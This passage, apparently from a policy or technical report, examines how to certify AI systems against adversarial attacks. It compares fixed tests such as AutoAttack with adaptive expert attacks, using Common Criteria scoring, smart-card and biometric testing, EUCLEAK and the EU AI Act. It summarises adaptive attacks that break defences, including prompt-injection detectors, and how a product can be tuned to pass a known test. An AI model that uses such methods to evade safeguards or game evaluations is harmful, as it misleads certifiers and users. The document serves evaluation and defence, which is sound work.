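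OLAS is more flexible about yes-or-no methods. It marks trueness and measurement uncertainty as not applicable, but expects a laboratory validating a new method to establish its detection limit and specificity. It also lists variability between operators as something to assess where appropriate, for instance when the method isn't automated. A laboratory could follow this approach by giving its experts some systems with planted flaws and others with proven robustness, then counting the correct verdicts. This would show how well the team finds known kinds of flaw, but it would be weaker evidence about a new kind of defence, where tailored attacks matter most.

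### Reproducing a fail and reproducing a pass

An expert who breaks a system leaves evidence that other people can check. If the requirement is 46% robust accuracy, the evidence might be a file of 10,000 altered images on which the model scores 30%. Another laboratory can confirm that every change is within the limit, run the model and count the errors. This check doesn't depend on whether the expert found the attack by careful analysis, a lucky guess or a tip from a former employee. In the terms of ISO/IEC 17025, the expert's search is method development and the laboratory's check is the test.

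Failures of randomised defences and language models take more care to reproduce, because the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an attack succeeds 30% of the time, a single rerun will usually fail, but ten independent reruns will include at least one success about 97% of the time. The laboratories therefore have to agree on the number of attempts. They must also agree on how to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the supplier must preserve the exact version of the product. The attack must also stay within the threat model, which the first attack that Zhang and colleagues published against "Ensemble everything everywhere" did not do.

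When experts fail to break a product, they leave only a record of what they tried. Another laboratory can rerun their programs and confirm that the attacks fail, but this provides little evidence about attacks that nobody tried. If a second team searches afresh and breaks the product, the verdict changes even though both laboratories followed the scheme and the first team may have reported its work accurately.

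ISO/IEC 17025 requires records that let someone repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Parts of an expert attack can meet this requirement.

| Part of the work | What another laboratory can repeat |
|---|---|
| Threat model, test inputs and pass mark | All of it, if the scheme states them precisely |
| Standard attacks run at the start | The same code, settings and budget |
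| Checks for a failing attack | The experiments, but perhaps not their interpretation |
| Ideas about where the defence is weak | The attacks based on them, but not the thinking |
| Decision to stop | A minimum number of hours or amount of computation |
| A successful attack | The saved inputs or program, on the same version of the product |

A scheme can require every laboratory to run the checks that Athalye and colleagues listed for detecting a failing attack. It could also require the kind of plot that Tramèr and colleagues made of k-Winners-Take-All, but it can't guarantee that anyone will see from the plot how to change the attack.

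### Agreement and detection in a worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a system has a serious flaw, and that each expert team has a 70% chance of finding it, independently of the others. One team will miss it 30% of the time. Two teams will disagree if exactly one of them finds it, which has a probability of

$$2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42.$$

If each team independently has a 30% chance of missing the flaw, three teams will all miss it with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. A fixed test that cannot detect the flaw would pass the system every time, in every laboratory. Anyone who compared the two methods only by how often their results agree would choose the fixed test.

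A scheme can improve both agreement and detection by treating several teams as one panel and failing the product if any team breaks it. Two separate panels of three would disagree about 5.3% of the time, compared with 42% for single teams. A panel costs about three times as much as a single team, but the extra teams don't increase the risk of failing a sound product, as long as someone checks every successful attack against the threat model and the pass mark.

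The scheme must also stop suppliers from choosing the result they like. If a supplier could take the flawed system to three laboratories, with one team each, and keep any certificate, at least one laboratory would pass the system 65.7% of the time ($1-0.7^3$). If a break by any of the three teams counted as a fail, the system would pass only 2.7% of the time. A certifier therefore needs to know about earlier applications and their results.

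The assumption of independence is generous. Experts read the same papers, use the same software and often learn from each other. Suppose instead that 20% of flawed systems have a flaw that no team would recognise, and that each team has an 87.5% chance of finding the flaw in any of the others. Each team still finds 70% of flaws overall, because $0.8\times0.875=0.7$. The probability that three teams all miss the flaw is now

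$$0.2+0.8\times0.125^3\approx0.202.$$

| Result for a flawed system | Independent teams | Teams with a shared blind spot | Fixed test blind to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assessment passes it | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Two assessments disagree | 42% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Three assessments all pass it | 2.7% | 20.2% | 100% |

When three teams share a blind spot, the panel misses more than seven times as many flaws, even though each team is as good as before. The teams also disagree less often, so a comparison between laboratories would make their work look more reproducible. Adding teams would barely help, since the miss rate cannot fall below 20%. Choosing teams with different backgrounds and tools would be better, just as combining different attacking models helped in *Adaptive Adversaries*.

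The fixed test is the worst choice in this example only because it cannot detect this flaw. It would catch some other flaws every time, including a few that a tired or badly chosen team might miss. It is therefore worth running before the experts start, and its successes should be counted along with theirs.

### Tuning a product to a known test

In the example, the fixed test's blind spot was an accident. Once a test is public, developers can also create blind spots, deliberately or not. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Madry and colleagues, who ran the CIFAR-10 challenge, reports an extreme case. A network trained on images from a one-step attack classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images. Under PGD, with the same limit on pixel changes, its accuracy was 0.0%. The researchers weren't trying to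 cheat, but they had trained the network against one particular attack, and it learned to defeat that attack without becoming robust.

Trial and error can have a similar effect. A supplier could try fifty versions of a defence and submit the one with the best AutoAttack score, which might be the version AutoAttack is worst at attacking rather than the most robust.

Repeated use doesn't always ruin a test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after researchers had spent years competing on the old ones. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models that had done best on the old images generally did best on the new ones too. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning to the old ones probably didn't cause the drop. But those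 tests measured ordinary accuracy. An attack has to search for errors, so a developer can improve the score by obstructing the search as well as by removing the errors.

Car makers faced a similar temptation with emissions tests, which followed a published pattern of speeds in a laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars turned their emission controls fully on only during the test, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to recognise partly because it was repeatable. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

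The EU has since added a road test, which applied to new car models from September 2017. The rules set limits on conditions such as temperature and the mix of city, country and motorway driving, but traffic and the driver make every trip different. Regulators accepted this less repeatable test because it was harder to cheat. At first, they let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, to allow for the extra variation and the lower accuracy of portable instruments, and to give manufacturers time to adapt.

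A certifier of AI systems could likewise publish the threat model and the rules for an attack but keep some of the attacks secret. Each assessment would reveal a little about the secret attacks, so the certifier would need to replace them regularly. A more lenient pass mark would be less useful here than in the emissions test. Such a pass mark can allow for small differences between runs, but missing an attack can change the measured robust accuracy by 30 points or more.

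### Treating an expert attack as an inspection

Certifiers could avoid some of these difficulties by treating an expert attack as an inspection, because inspections leave room for professional judgement. The requirement could then be general, such as "the system withstands a skilled attacker who knows how it works". CEN-CENELEC assign inspection a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17020, and explain that certification can draw on tests, inspections or both. A laboratory could run the fixed attacks as a test, experts could then inspect the defence and try to break it, and the certification body would consider both results.

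The scheme would have to set this up openly. A testing laboratory may include opinions and interpretations in its report if it documents the basis for them and authorised staff issue them. But a note in ISO/IEC 17025, which IECEx reproduces, says it is important to distinguish these from inspection statements and statements of conformity. A laboratory therefore could not simply attach an expert's opinion to an AutoAttack result and treat the combination as a passed test.

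Calling the work an inspection does not change the probabilities. Two inspectors who each have an independent 70% chance of finding a flaw will still disagree 42% of the time, and that disagreement affects anyone who relies on the certificate.

The most obvious objection is unequal treatment. Two suppliers could submit products with equally serious flaws, and one might be refused a certificate because it happened to get the better attack team. That supplier can't reasonably claim that its product is sound, since anyone can rerun the attack, but it can complain that an equally weak competitor was certified. A fixed test treats both suppliers alike, although it may certify both weak products. Panels of several teams and a common minimum effort would reduce the inequality but not remove it.

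If inspectors refuse a certificate because they have a working attack, the appeal body can ask another laboratory to check the altered inputs, and most of the argument will be about whether the attack was within the threat model. A refusal based only on suspicion is much harder to review, for example when an inspector believes that a defence masks its gradients but ran out of time to break it. The February 2024 text of the EU AI Act, which CEN-CENELEC quote, requires a notified body that refuses a certificate to give "detailed reasons for its refusal". An inspector's doubts might satisfy that wording, but they would give the supplier little to test or refute.

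A scheme could allow inspectors to refuse a certificate only when they can demonstrate an attack. If they only suspect a weakness, they could be given more time or another team could be brought in. This would make every refusal reproducible, but some products that the inspectors distrust would pass. Inspectors would also lose part of the freedom that makes inspection attractive, since a bridge inspector can reject a bad design without waiting for the bridge to collapse.

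Legal certainty is harder to provide. A supplier can run a fixed test before applying and have a good idea of the result. If it faces an expert inspection instead, it can hire its own attackers, fix whatever they find and still fail because the certifier's team thinks of an attack they missed. To know what it must withstand, a supplier can reasonably ask for the threat model, the pass mark and the minimum effort in advance, but telling it which attacks the experts will use would turn the inspection into a fixed test.

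## How security and biometric certification already require expert attacks

Security certifiers tell suppliers how strong an attacker their product must withstand, but not which attacks that attacker will use. The best-known framework is the Common Criteria, an international set of rules for evaluating IT products such as smart cards and firewalls. ISO/IEC 15408 contains the criteria, and ISO/IEC 18045 sets out how evaluators should apply them. Government agencies in twelve countries share the copyright in a parallel version of the method, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Governments in the Common Criteria arrangement recognise one another's certificates, so they have good reason to want evaluators in different countries to reach similar verdicts.

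### An attacker of stated strength

A supplier first writes a security target, which states what the product protects, against whom and in what surroundings. Evaluators from a licensed laboratory then study the design and try to break the product. The Common Criteria method defines two verbs for this work. Evaluators "check" something by comparing it with a requirement, which takes no expertise, and "examine" it by reaching a verdict through expert analysis. Two competent evaluators are most likely to differ when they examine something.

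Vulnerability assessment (AVA_VAN) has five levels. At each higher level, the evaluators search more thoroughly, the product has to resist a stronger attacker, or both.

| Level | How evaluators look for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Public sources, and anything they notice in other work | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | The same, plus an unstructured analysis | Basic |
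| AVA_VAN.3 | An analysis focused on areas of concern in the design | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | A methodical analysis, planned in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | A methodical analysis, planned in advance | High |

At the two lowest AVA_VAN levels, evaluators need to know about flaws that appear in security bulletins and similar sources. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, their search must also cover conference papers and university theses. The same rule would be useful for neural networks, because Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied without inventing a new technique.

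The planning rule for the top two levels would also apply to AI certification. Evaluators have to state what evidence they will examine, how, and for what kinds of weakness, such as mishandling malformed input at any external interface. For a defended classifier, the plan might be to remove each part of the defence in turn, or replace it with a smooth approximation, and see whether the attack gets stronger.

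The method lets evaluators use any attack except one on a cryptographic algorithm itself, though they still look for mistakes in how the product implements the algorithm. Cryptographers study the widely used algorithms in public, often for decades. Nobody does this for the weights of one supplier's network, so a scheme for neural networks would have to include weaknesses in the model.

Evaluators sometimes read a specification and remember a flaw in a similar product. The Common Criteria method describes this as "not reproducible in approach", but requires documentation that lets others repeat the conclusion. For focused analysis, it assumes that a second evaluator could take different steps and still reach the same conclusion. That assumption may be reasonable for a familiar type of product, but it is harder to believe for neural networks, because the two tailored attacks on the random-resizing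 defence produced widely different results.

### Counting the effort

When evaluators find an attack that works, they calculate its attack potential, a score for the effort it needs, by adding up points for five factors. The values below come from the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 18045. ISO/IEC (2026) published a new edition in May, free of charge, and a scheme that starts now should use the values in that edition. The final draft of the new edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists the annex on vulnerability assessment as normative, which makes it part of the requirements, whereas the 2022 annex was only informative.

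| Factor | Points in the 2022 edition |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
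| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke types 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High. An attack worth 21 points therefore fails a product at AVA_VAN.5 but not at AVA_VAN.4. If $A$ is the set of successful attacks and $S(a)$ is the score of attack $a$, the product fails when

$$\min_{a\in A}S(a)<\tau,$$

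where the threshold $\tau$ is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5.

Scoring attacks by the effort they require has the same bias as measuring robust accuracy. Evaluators can score only the attacks they have found, so the lowest score is an upper bound on the effort a real attacker would need.

A product can also pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes more effort than the certification level covers. Under FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from the Swedish certification scheme, evaluators need to report only those that require an attacker one category above that level. At AVA_VAN.2, they would report a weakness that requires an Enhanced-Basic attacker, but wouldn't have to report one that requires a Moderate attacker.

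The scores are approximate. The Common Criteria method states that nobody has proved the values mathematically and that they may need adjusting for a particular technology. Evaluators may choose values between those in the table, and they often estimate the effort of a full attack without carrying it out. The method's worked example also seems to contain an error. In it, an attacker guesses a four-digit PIN on an unguarded terminal that allows 60 attempts an hour. With 5,026 permitted PINs, a correct guess takes 42 hours on average. The example gives this attack 1 point, but the table gives 1 point for an attack lasting between a day and a week and another for "easy" access, so the total should be at least 2. The difference doesn't change the verdict in this example, but a single point could change it for a score near a boundary.

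### A road-sign classifier as an illustration

The attack and all the scores in this example are invented. A supplier submits a camera system that recognises road signs and includes a defence against altered images. An expert attacker wants to design stickers that make the system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attacker obtains the design documents, which the supplier shares with its partners under a non-disclosure agreement. The attacker spends six weeks adapting an attack on a rented cluster of graphics processors, and then needs only a few minutes at the roadside. Later, someone publishes both the attack program and the model's weights.

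| Factor | First attack | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six weeks: 7 | Three days: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **21 (High)** | **5 (Basic)** |

The first attack would cause the system to fail only at AVA_VAN.5. After publication, the unchanged system would fail at every level. The same can happen to a smart card, but with software it can happen very fast because anyone can copy the program.

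The verdict could also change with the laboratory's assumptions about the attacker. If a second laboratory assumed that attackers already know the design, as Kerckhoffs' principle advises, it would give no points for knowledge of the product. The total would fall from 21 to 18, and the system would fail at AVA_VAN.4 as well. If a coding agent let a proficient person adapt the attack in a week, the original total would fall to 12, and the system would fail at AVA_VAN.3 too. Laboratories would therefore have to agree on which tools an attacker has, and update that assumption as the tools improve.

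Success is also harder to define for an attack on a classifier than for one on a smart card. An attacker who extracts a card's secret key has clearly broken it, but a classifier makes some errors under almost any attack. The CIFAR-10 challenge network misclassifies more than half of the test images under AutoAttack, which a proficient person could probably run within a day, giving the attack a score of about 3 points. If one error counted as a break, even the best available image classifiers would fail at AVA_VAN.1. A scheme would first have to set a tolerable error rate, such as 5% of stop signs with stickers up to a given size, and then score the easiest attack that exceeds it.

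Standards writers have begun adapting the scale. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), from the working group that maintains both standards, describes a planned attack-potential table for deep-learning image recognition. The table, ISO/IEC 25959, will cover uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, but was still a working draft in March. A related project, ISO/IEC 26160, would extend the Common Criteria to AI functions. The group is also studying whether AI systems and cloud services fit the framework's idea of a product as something that runs on the customer's premises; a hosted model that its provider changes every few weeks would be a poor fit.

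### The shared attacks of smart-card evaluators

Smart-card evaluators use their own scale, which scores identification and exploitation separately. Identification is finding an attack and making it work for the first time, and exploitation is repeating it on another card. Thiebeauld (2015) scores an attack that extracts an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. Identification scores 17 points because it takes an expert less than a month with specialised equipment and closely guarded design information. Exploitation scores another 9 because it takes a proficient person less than a day with specialised equipment and public information.

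The separation would suit neural networks well. In the road-sign example, nearly all the effort goes into designing the stickers, and printing another set costs almost nothing. A single total doesn't show this difference, which determines whether the attack threatens one car or every car of that model. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a presentation from an industry association for secure chips and devices, raises the same concern about connected devices. It calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and lists software-only evaluation and attacks in several parts among the difficulties.

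A group of specialists keeps the smart-card scale consistent. Merle's *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards* describes its members as hardware and card vendors, software developers, evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. The group wanted evaluations to give comparable results, including where they depend on expert analysis. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) draws on the group's experience of past evaluations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a version for the European certification scheme, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025).

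The published guidance includes examples of attack methods, but the group keeps its more detailed catalogue confidential. Every laboratory can therefore start from the same known attacks without outsiders learning how to break bank cards. The secrecy does little to stop large suppliers from tuning products to the catalogue, because vendors belong to the group, and it prevents independent researchers from pointing out what the catalogue lacks. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for the chips in connected devices, instead publishes its list of attack methods.

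Certifiers of neural networks could compile much of such a catalogue from public research. The warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues and the six themes of Tramèr and colleagues would be a good start. Regular meetings where laboratories score the same attacks would also help by revealing disagreements over points. But smart cards are a narrow class of product with a few large manufacturers. A catalogue for image classifiers would be of limited use to a laboratory testing an agent that reads email, and the defences in both fields change quickly.

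Smart-card evaluators can also practise on "open samples", cards whose secrets they already know, before attacking a normal card. ENISA has rules for scoring attacks developed this way, since a real attacker might not be able to get an open sample. White-box access to a neural network is similar. A laboratory could use the weights to find an attack quickly, then add points to the attack's score for the effort an outsider would need to obtain the weights or attack without them.

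### A fixed test for cryptographic modules

Certifiers of cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and encrypt data, can instead use repeatable tests. A module's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions may reveal something about its key, and attackers can exploit these side channels without opening the device. ISO/IEC 17825, now in its second edition (ISO/IEC, 2024), specifies the tests for such leaks in modules at the two highest of the four security levels. An overview of the standard describes the approach as "push-button" testing at moderate cost. This makes it the closest counterpart to AutoAttack in established certification.

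A common leakage test records a signal, such as power consumption, while the module processes two groups of inputs. The laboratory then compares the groups at each moment of the recording. If $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average signals, $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are their variances, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of recordings, it computes

$$t=\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

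A value far from zero suggests that the signal depends on the data. The test doesn't require extracting the key or devising an attack, so an operator with little experience can run it.

Whitnall and Oswald criticised the standard's error rates and coverage in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, which appeared before the second edition. A test of this kind can fail a module that has no leak. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the laboratory fails a module if $t$ is above 4.5 or below −4.5 at any of 10,000 moments. Chance alone produces such a value at any given moment about 7 times in a million. If the moments were independent, a module with no leak would fail about 7% of the time. Values at neighbouring moments are usually correlated, which lowers this figure by an amount that depends on the module.

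The test can also miss real leaks. Suppose a leak shifts the average signal by 5% of its standard deviation at one moment. With 5,000 recordings in each group, the expected value of $t$ is 2.5, and the test detects the leak about 2% of the time. With 50,000 recordings in each group, the expected value is 7.9, and the test almost always detects it. The verdict therefore depends heavily on the number of recordings, much as the score of the CIFAR-10 challenge network depends on the number of restarts.

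However many recordings it uses, a comparison of averages cannot detect a leak that changes only how widely the signal varies, or one that appears only when an attacker combines measurements from two moments. Designers often protect chips by splitting each secret value into random parts, which can make the averages equal while leaving such leaks in place. An expert who understood the protection would look for these leaks.

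Laboratories could copy this approach's clear instructions, low cost and fixed number of measurements when testing neural networks, and AutoAttack already offers much the same. Such tests would also miss weaknesses, but they would mostly avoid false alarms. A leakage test can fail a module that no attacker could exploit, because it detects a statistical difference without recovering a key. When AutoAttack succeeds, however, it produces an altered image that anyone can check.

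### Fake fingers and the worst result

Biometric systems, such as fingerprint readers and face scanners, need tests in which someone makes a convincing fake. ISO/IEC (2017) define a presentation attack as showing an artefact or a human characteristic to the sensor to interfere with the system's policy. An attacker might use a silicone finger to unlock someone else's phone. In the current edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, ISO/IEC (2023) cover how laboratories create, prepare and use such artefacts, and recommend repeated rounds of testing to find the ones that work best. The laboratory therefore has some freedom to adapt, but it works at a stated attack potential and counts the results in a standard way.

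Fakes made by the same recipe form a "species". Printed photographs of faces might be one species and silicone masks another. For species $s$, the attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of $N_s$ attempts that the system wrongly accepts as genuine:

$$\mathrm{APCER}_s=\frac{k_s}{N_s},$$

where $k_s$ is the number of wrongly accepted attempts. For each attack potential, the laboratory reports the rate for the worst species. Suppose that a face scanner accepts 1% of printed photographs, 2% of videos and 18% of silicone masks. The average is 7%, but the reported rate is 18%, since an attacker who can make a mask has no reason to use a photograph.

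Testers of AI systems could adopt this rule immediately. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, averaging PIGuard's 0% under the fixed attack with its 71% under the search would have been meaningless. Testers of classifiers could follow a stricter rule and combine attacks image by image, as AutoAttack already does, which can give a lower score than the worst single attack. This is possible because a tester can try every attack on the same digital image, whereas each use of a mask or photograph is a separate attempt.

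A low error rate applies only to the fakes that the laboratory made. If 150 independent attempts with one kind of mask all fail, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true error rate for those masks is below about 2%. It learns much less about masks from a more skilled maker. Natural variation between fakes of the same kind, or "species", makes this worse, and ISO/IEC treat it as a statistical problem that test designers must address. *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, 2024), a Czech edition, defines the creator of a species as an "individual or mechanism", so the attacker need not be human. A comparable AI scheme could use the same definition to cover agents that write attacks.

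The ISO/IEC (2023) standard covers only attacks at the sensor and excludes any assessment of the whole system's security. Stickers on a road sign closely resemble a presentation attack, since the attacker changes what the camera sees. A standard for hidden instructions in an agent's email would need a broader scope, because the damage depends on which tools the agent can use and what it is allowed to do with them.

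### A fixed amount of expert time

Another compromise is to let experts choose their attacks but limit how long they spend. CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (EN 17640, 2022) lets a scheme set the time and workload before an evaluation starts. The methodology combines routine conformance tests with a vulnerability review, penetration testing and, where necessary, an analysis of the cryptography. It also defines skill levels for evaluators, estimates the work for each task, and gives a method for calculating attack potential.

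Several countries were already running schemes like this. CEN-CENELEC's *New EN 17640 helps evaluate the cybersecurity of ICT products* (2022) lists the French CSPN, Spanish LINCE, German BSZ and Dutch BSPA, whose experts contributed more than a decade of experience to the standard. It is intended for all three assurance levels in the EU's Cybersecurity Act (basic, substantial and high). The Estonian standards body EVS's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2026) incorporates a 2026 amendment. The draft of that amendment adds rules on composition, meaning the evaluation of products made from separate components, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*. Such rules could matter for AI products, since many suppliers build on another company's model.

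A time limit makes the cost predictable and gives every supplier the same number of expert days, but different teams can still reach different verdicts. Suppose a team is equally likely to find a certain flaw on any day of work and would need 20 days on average. In 25 days, it would have a 71% chance of finding the flaw, and two independent teams would disagree about 41% of the time. In 50 days, each team would have a 92% chance, and they would disagree about 15% of the time. Doubling the time improves both detection and agreement, but it also doubles the cost, and it doesn't help if the team would never recognise the flaw.

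For neural networks, a scheme would have to fix the amount of computation as well as the number of days, because a longer search can break a defence that survived a short one, as Yao and colleagues found. Two teams given the same number of days but different computers could easily reach opposite verdicts on such a defence. The scheme should also start counting the days only when the supplier has delivered a model that runs. Otherwise, badly organised code would give the supplier an advantage, since the experts would spend part of their time repairing it. Carlini and colleagues' agents often failed at this stage on AutoAdvExBench.

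A certificate from a fixed-time evaluation supports the modest claim that experts of a stated skill found no disqualifying attack in a set number of days. An ordinary buyer may find this more useful than a claim that the product is secure, provided the certificate gives that number of days.

### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

Even repeated expert evaluations can miss a serious flaw. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a weakness in a cryptographic library from Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure chips. The time the library took to compute a modular inversion, one step of a digital signature, varied slightly with secret values. An attacker who had a device that used the library could measure its electromagnetic emissions, recover the private key and clone the device. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common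 Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

NinjaLab first studied a programmable smart-card platform with a similar Infineon chip, much as evaluators use open samples. This helped them understand how the library worked before they attacked a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. They then found that newer Infineon chips had the same weakness.

If the 80 evaluations had been independent and each had a 5% chance of finding the flaw, the probability of at least one finding it would have been $1-0.95^{80}$, or about 98%. Either the chance was far below 5% each time, or the evaluators shared a blind spot, or both. The evaluations were probably not 80 fresh attempts, since the framework allows evaluators to build on earlier results for the same component. Measuring reproducibility by comparing these verdicts would have shown perfect agreement, even though every evaluation missed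 the flaw.

The flaw was difficult to exploit. Swissbit, another manufacturer whose security keys were affected, explains in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) that an attacker needs physical possession of the key, specialised equipment and advanced expertise. It rated the severity at only 4.9 out of 10. But a top-level certificate is supposed to cover difficult attacks. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security apparently had to recertify some products, which met the security criteria only with updated software.

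NinjaLab had also made such a discovery before. Roche recalls in *EUCLEAK* that the company extracted keys from a Google security key in 2021 through a flaw in the cryptographic library of an old NXP chip, last certified under Common Criteria in 2015. Two discoveries by one small company don't show how often expert evaluations miss flaws, because nobody counts the flaws that remain hidden. They also don't show that a fixed test would have done better. But they suggest that certifiers should look outside their usual group of laboratories, for instance by paying independent researchers to attack certified products.

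Other laboratories can check a published attack like this one. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a client asked the security company NCC Group to duplicate EUCLEAK in late 2024. A scheme for AI systems could use such outside findings to reopen certificates, but the certifier would need to know which products share the affected component. One base model may support hundreds of products, just as Infineon's library supported both security keys and identity chips. An attack on the model might work on all of them, or a supplier's own filters and limits might stop it. The certifier would have to retest each product to find out.

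## Whether AI rules and standards can require adaptive testing

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to protect high-risk AI systems against attack. High-risk systems include software for recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act doesn't mention adaptive attacks. It leaves most testing details to technical standards, and the standards bodies had not finished the relevant ones by late 2026.

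### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that these terms have a different meaning in the Act than in machine-learning research. In the Act, robustness means resilience to accidental errors, faults and inconsistencies, while deliberate manipulation comes under cybersecurity, so what researchers call adversarial robustness is mostly a cybersecurity requirement. Article 15(5) requires systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

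The Act sets no pass mark. Protection must suit the circumstances and risks, and providers must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't require complete resistance, because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers keep adapting. They also note that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers.

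A regulator could argue that the state of the art already includes adaptive testing. By 2020, nearly all the developers whose defences Tramèr and colleagues studied had tried some form of it. But a provider of recruitment software could reply that few companies in its industry do adaptive testing, and Article 15 doesn't settle which argument is right.

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. This leaves room for adaptive testing, because a provider can define the metric and the threshold without choosing the attack. For example, "at least 46% robust accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 8" is a complete requirement, and an expert can still use any attack within that limit.

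Another difficulty is that the Act regulates whole systems, whereas most research tests single models. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring an assessment of each component and then a combined judgement of the system. This approach could miss an attack that works only on the components together. For example, a classifier and a detector might each do well alone, but an expert might still find images that fool both at once, as happened with the detector by Roth and colleagues. An assessor who follows this reading should therefore also attack the complete system.

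### Who assesses the system and what they can see

Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers themselves assess most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment, education and credit scoring. This procedure, called internal control, involves no outside body. If a standard required adaptive attacks, these providers would have to attack their own systems or hire someone to do it.

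Under a separate rule for biometric systems, such as those for remote face recognition, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission has formally recognised, or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system, or in some cases, such as systems for the police, a public authority acting as one. A weak standard could therefore both set an easy test and exempt the provider from outside assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the rules for that product, with some additions from the AI Act.

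Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. This gives it a legal basis for designing its own attack.

However, the notified body can see the model and its parameters only if it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking conformity and found them insufficient, and it must give reasons for its request. Three of AutoAttack's four components need gradients, which in practice require the weights. A notified body might therefore be unable at first to run even the standard automated procedure on its own computers, or to have an expert carry out a white-box attack. It could instead design an attack program and require the provider to run it as a further test. This would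 work for a single attack, but experts revise their attacks after each failure, and they would have to go through the provider every time. A standard could require providers to prepare a copy of the model for supervised testing before the notified body asks for access, so that granting it would be less disruptive.

Nolte and colleagues explain that a system certified under the EU's Cybersecurity Act is also presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, insofar as the certificate covers them. One scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, the European version of the Common Criteria, already requires expert attacks. EU law therefore doesn't generally prohibit certificates that depend on such attacks, although this scheme doesn't yet have a suitable method for neural networks.

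A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement was partly due to late standards, but the new dates will not move if the standards are late again. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A provider could therefore sell a system in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design later, avoid the new requirements.

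### What a harmonised standard does

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider that uses another method must demonstrate conformity in its own way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives this presumption once CEN and CENELEC have published it and the Commission has confirmed that it accurately reflects the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

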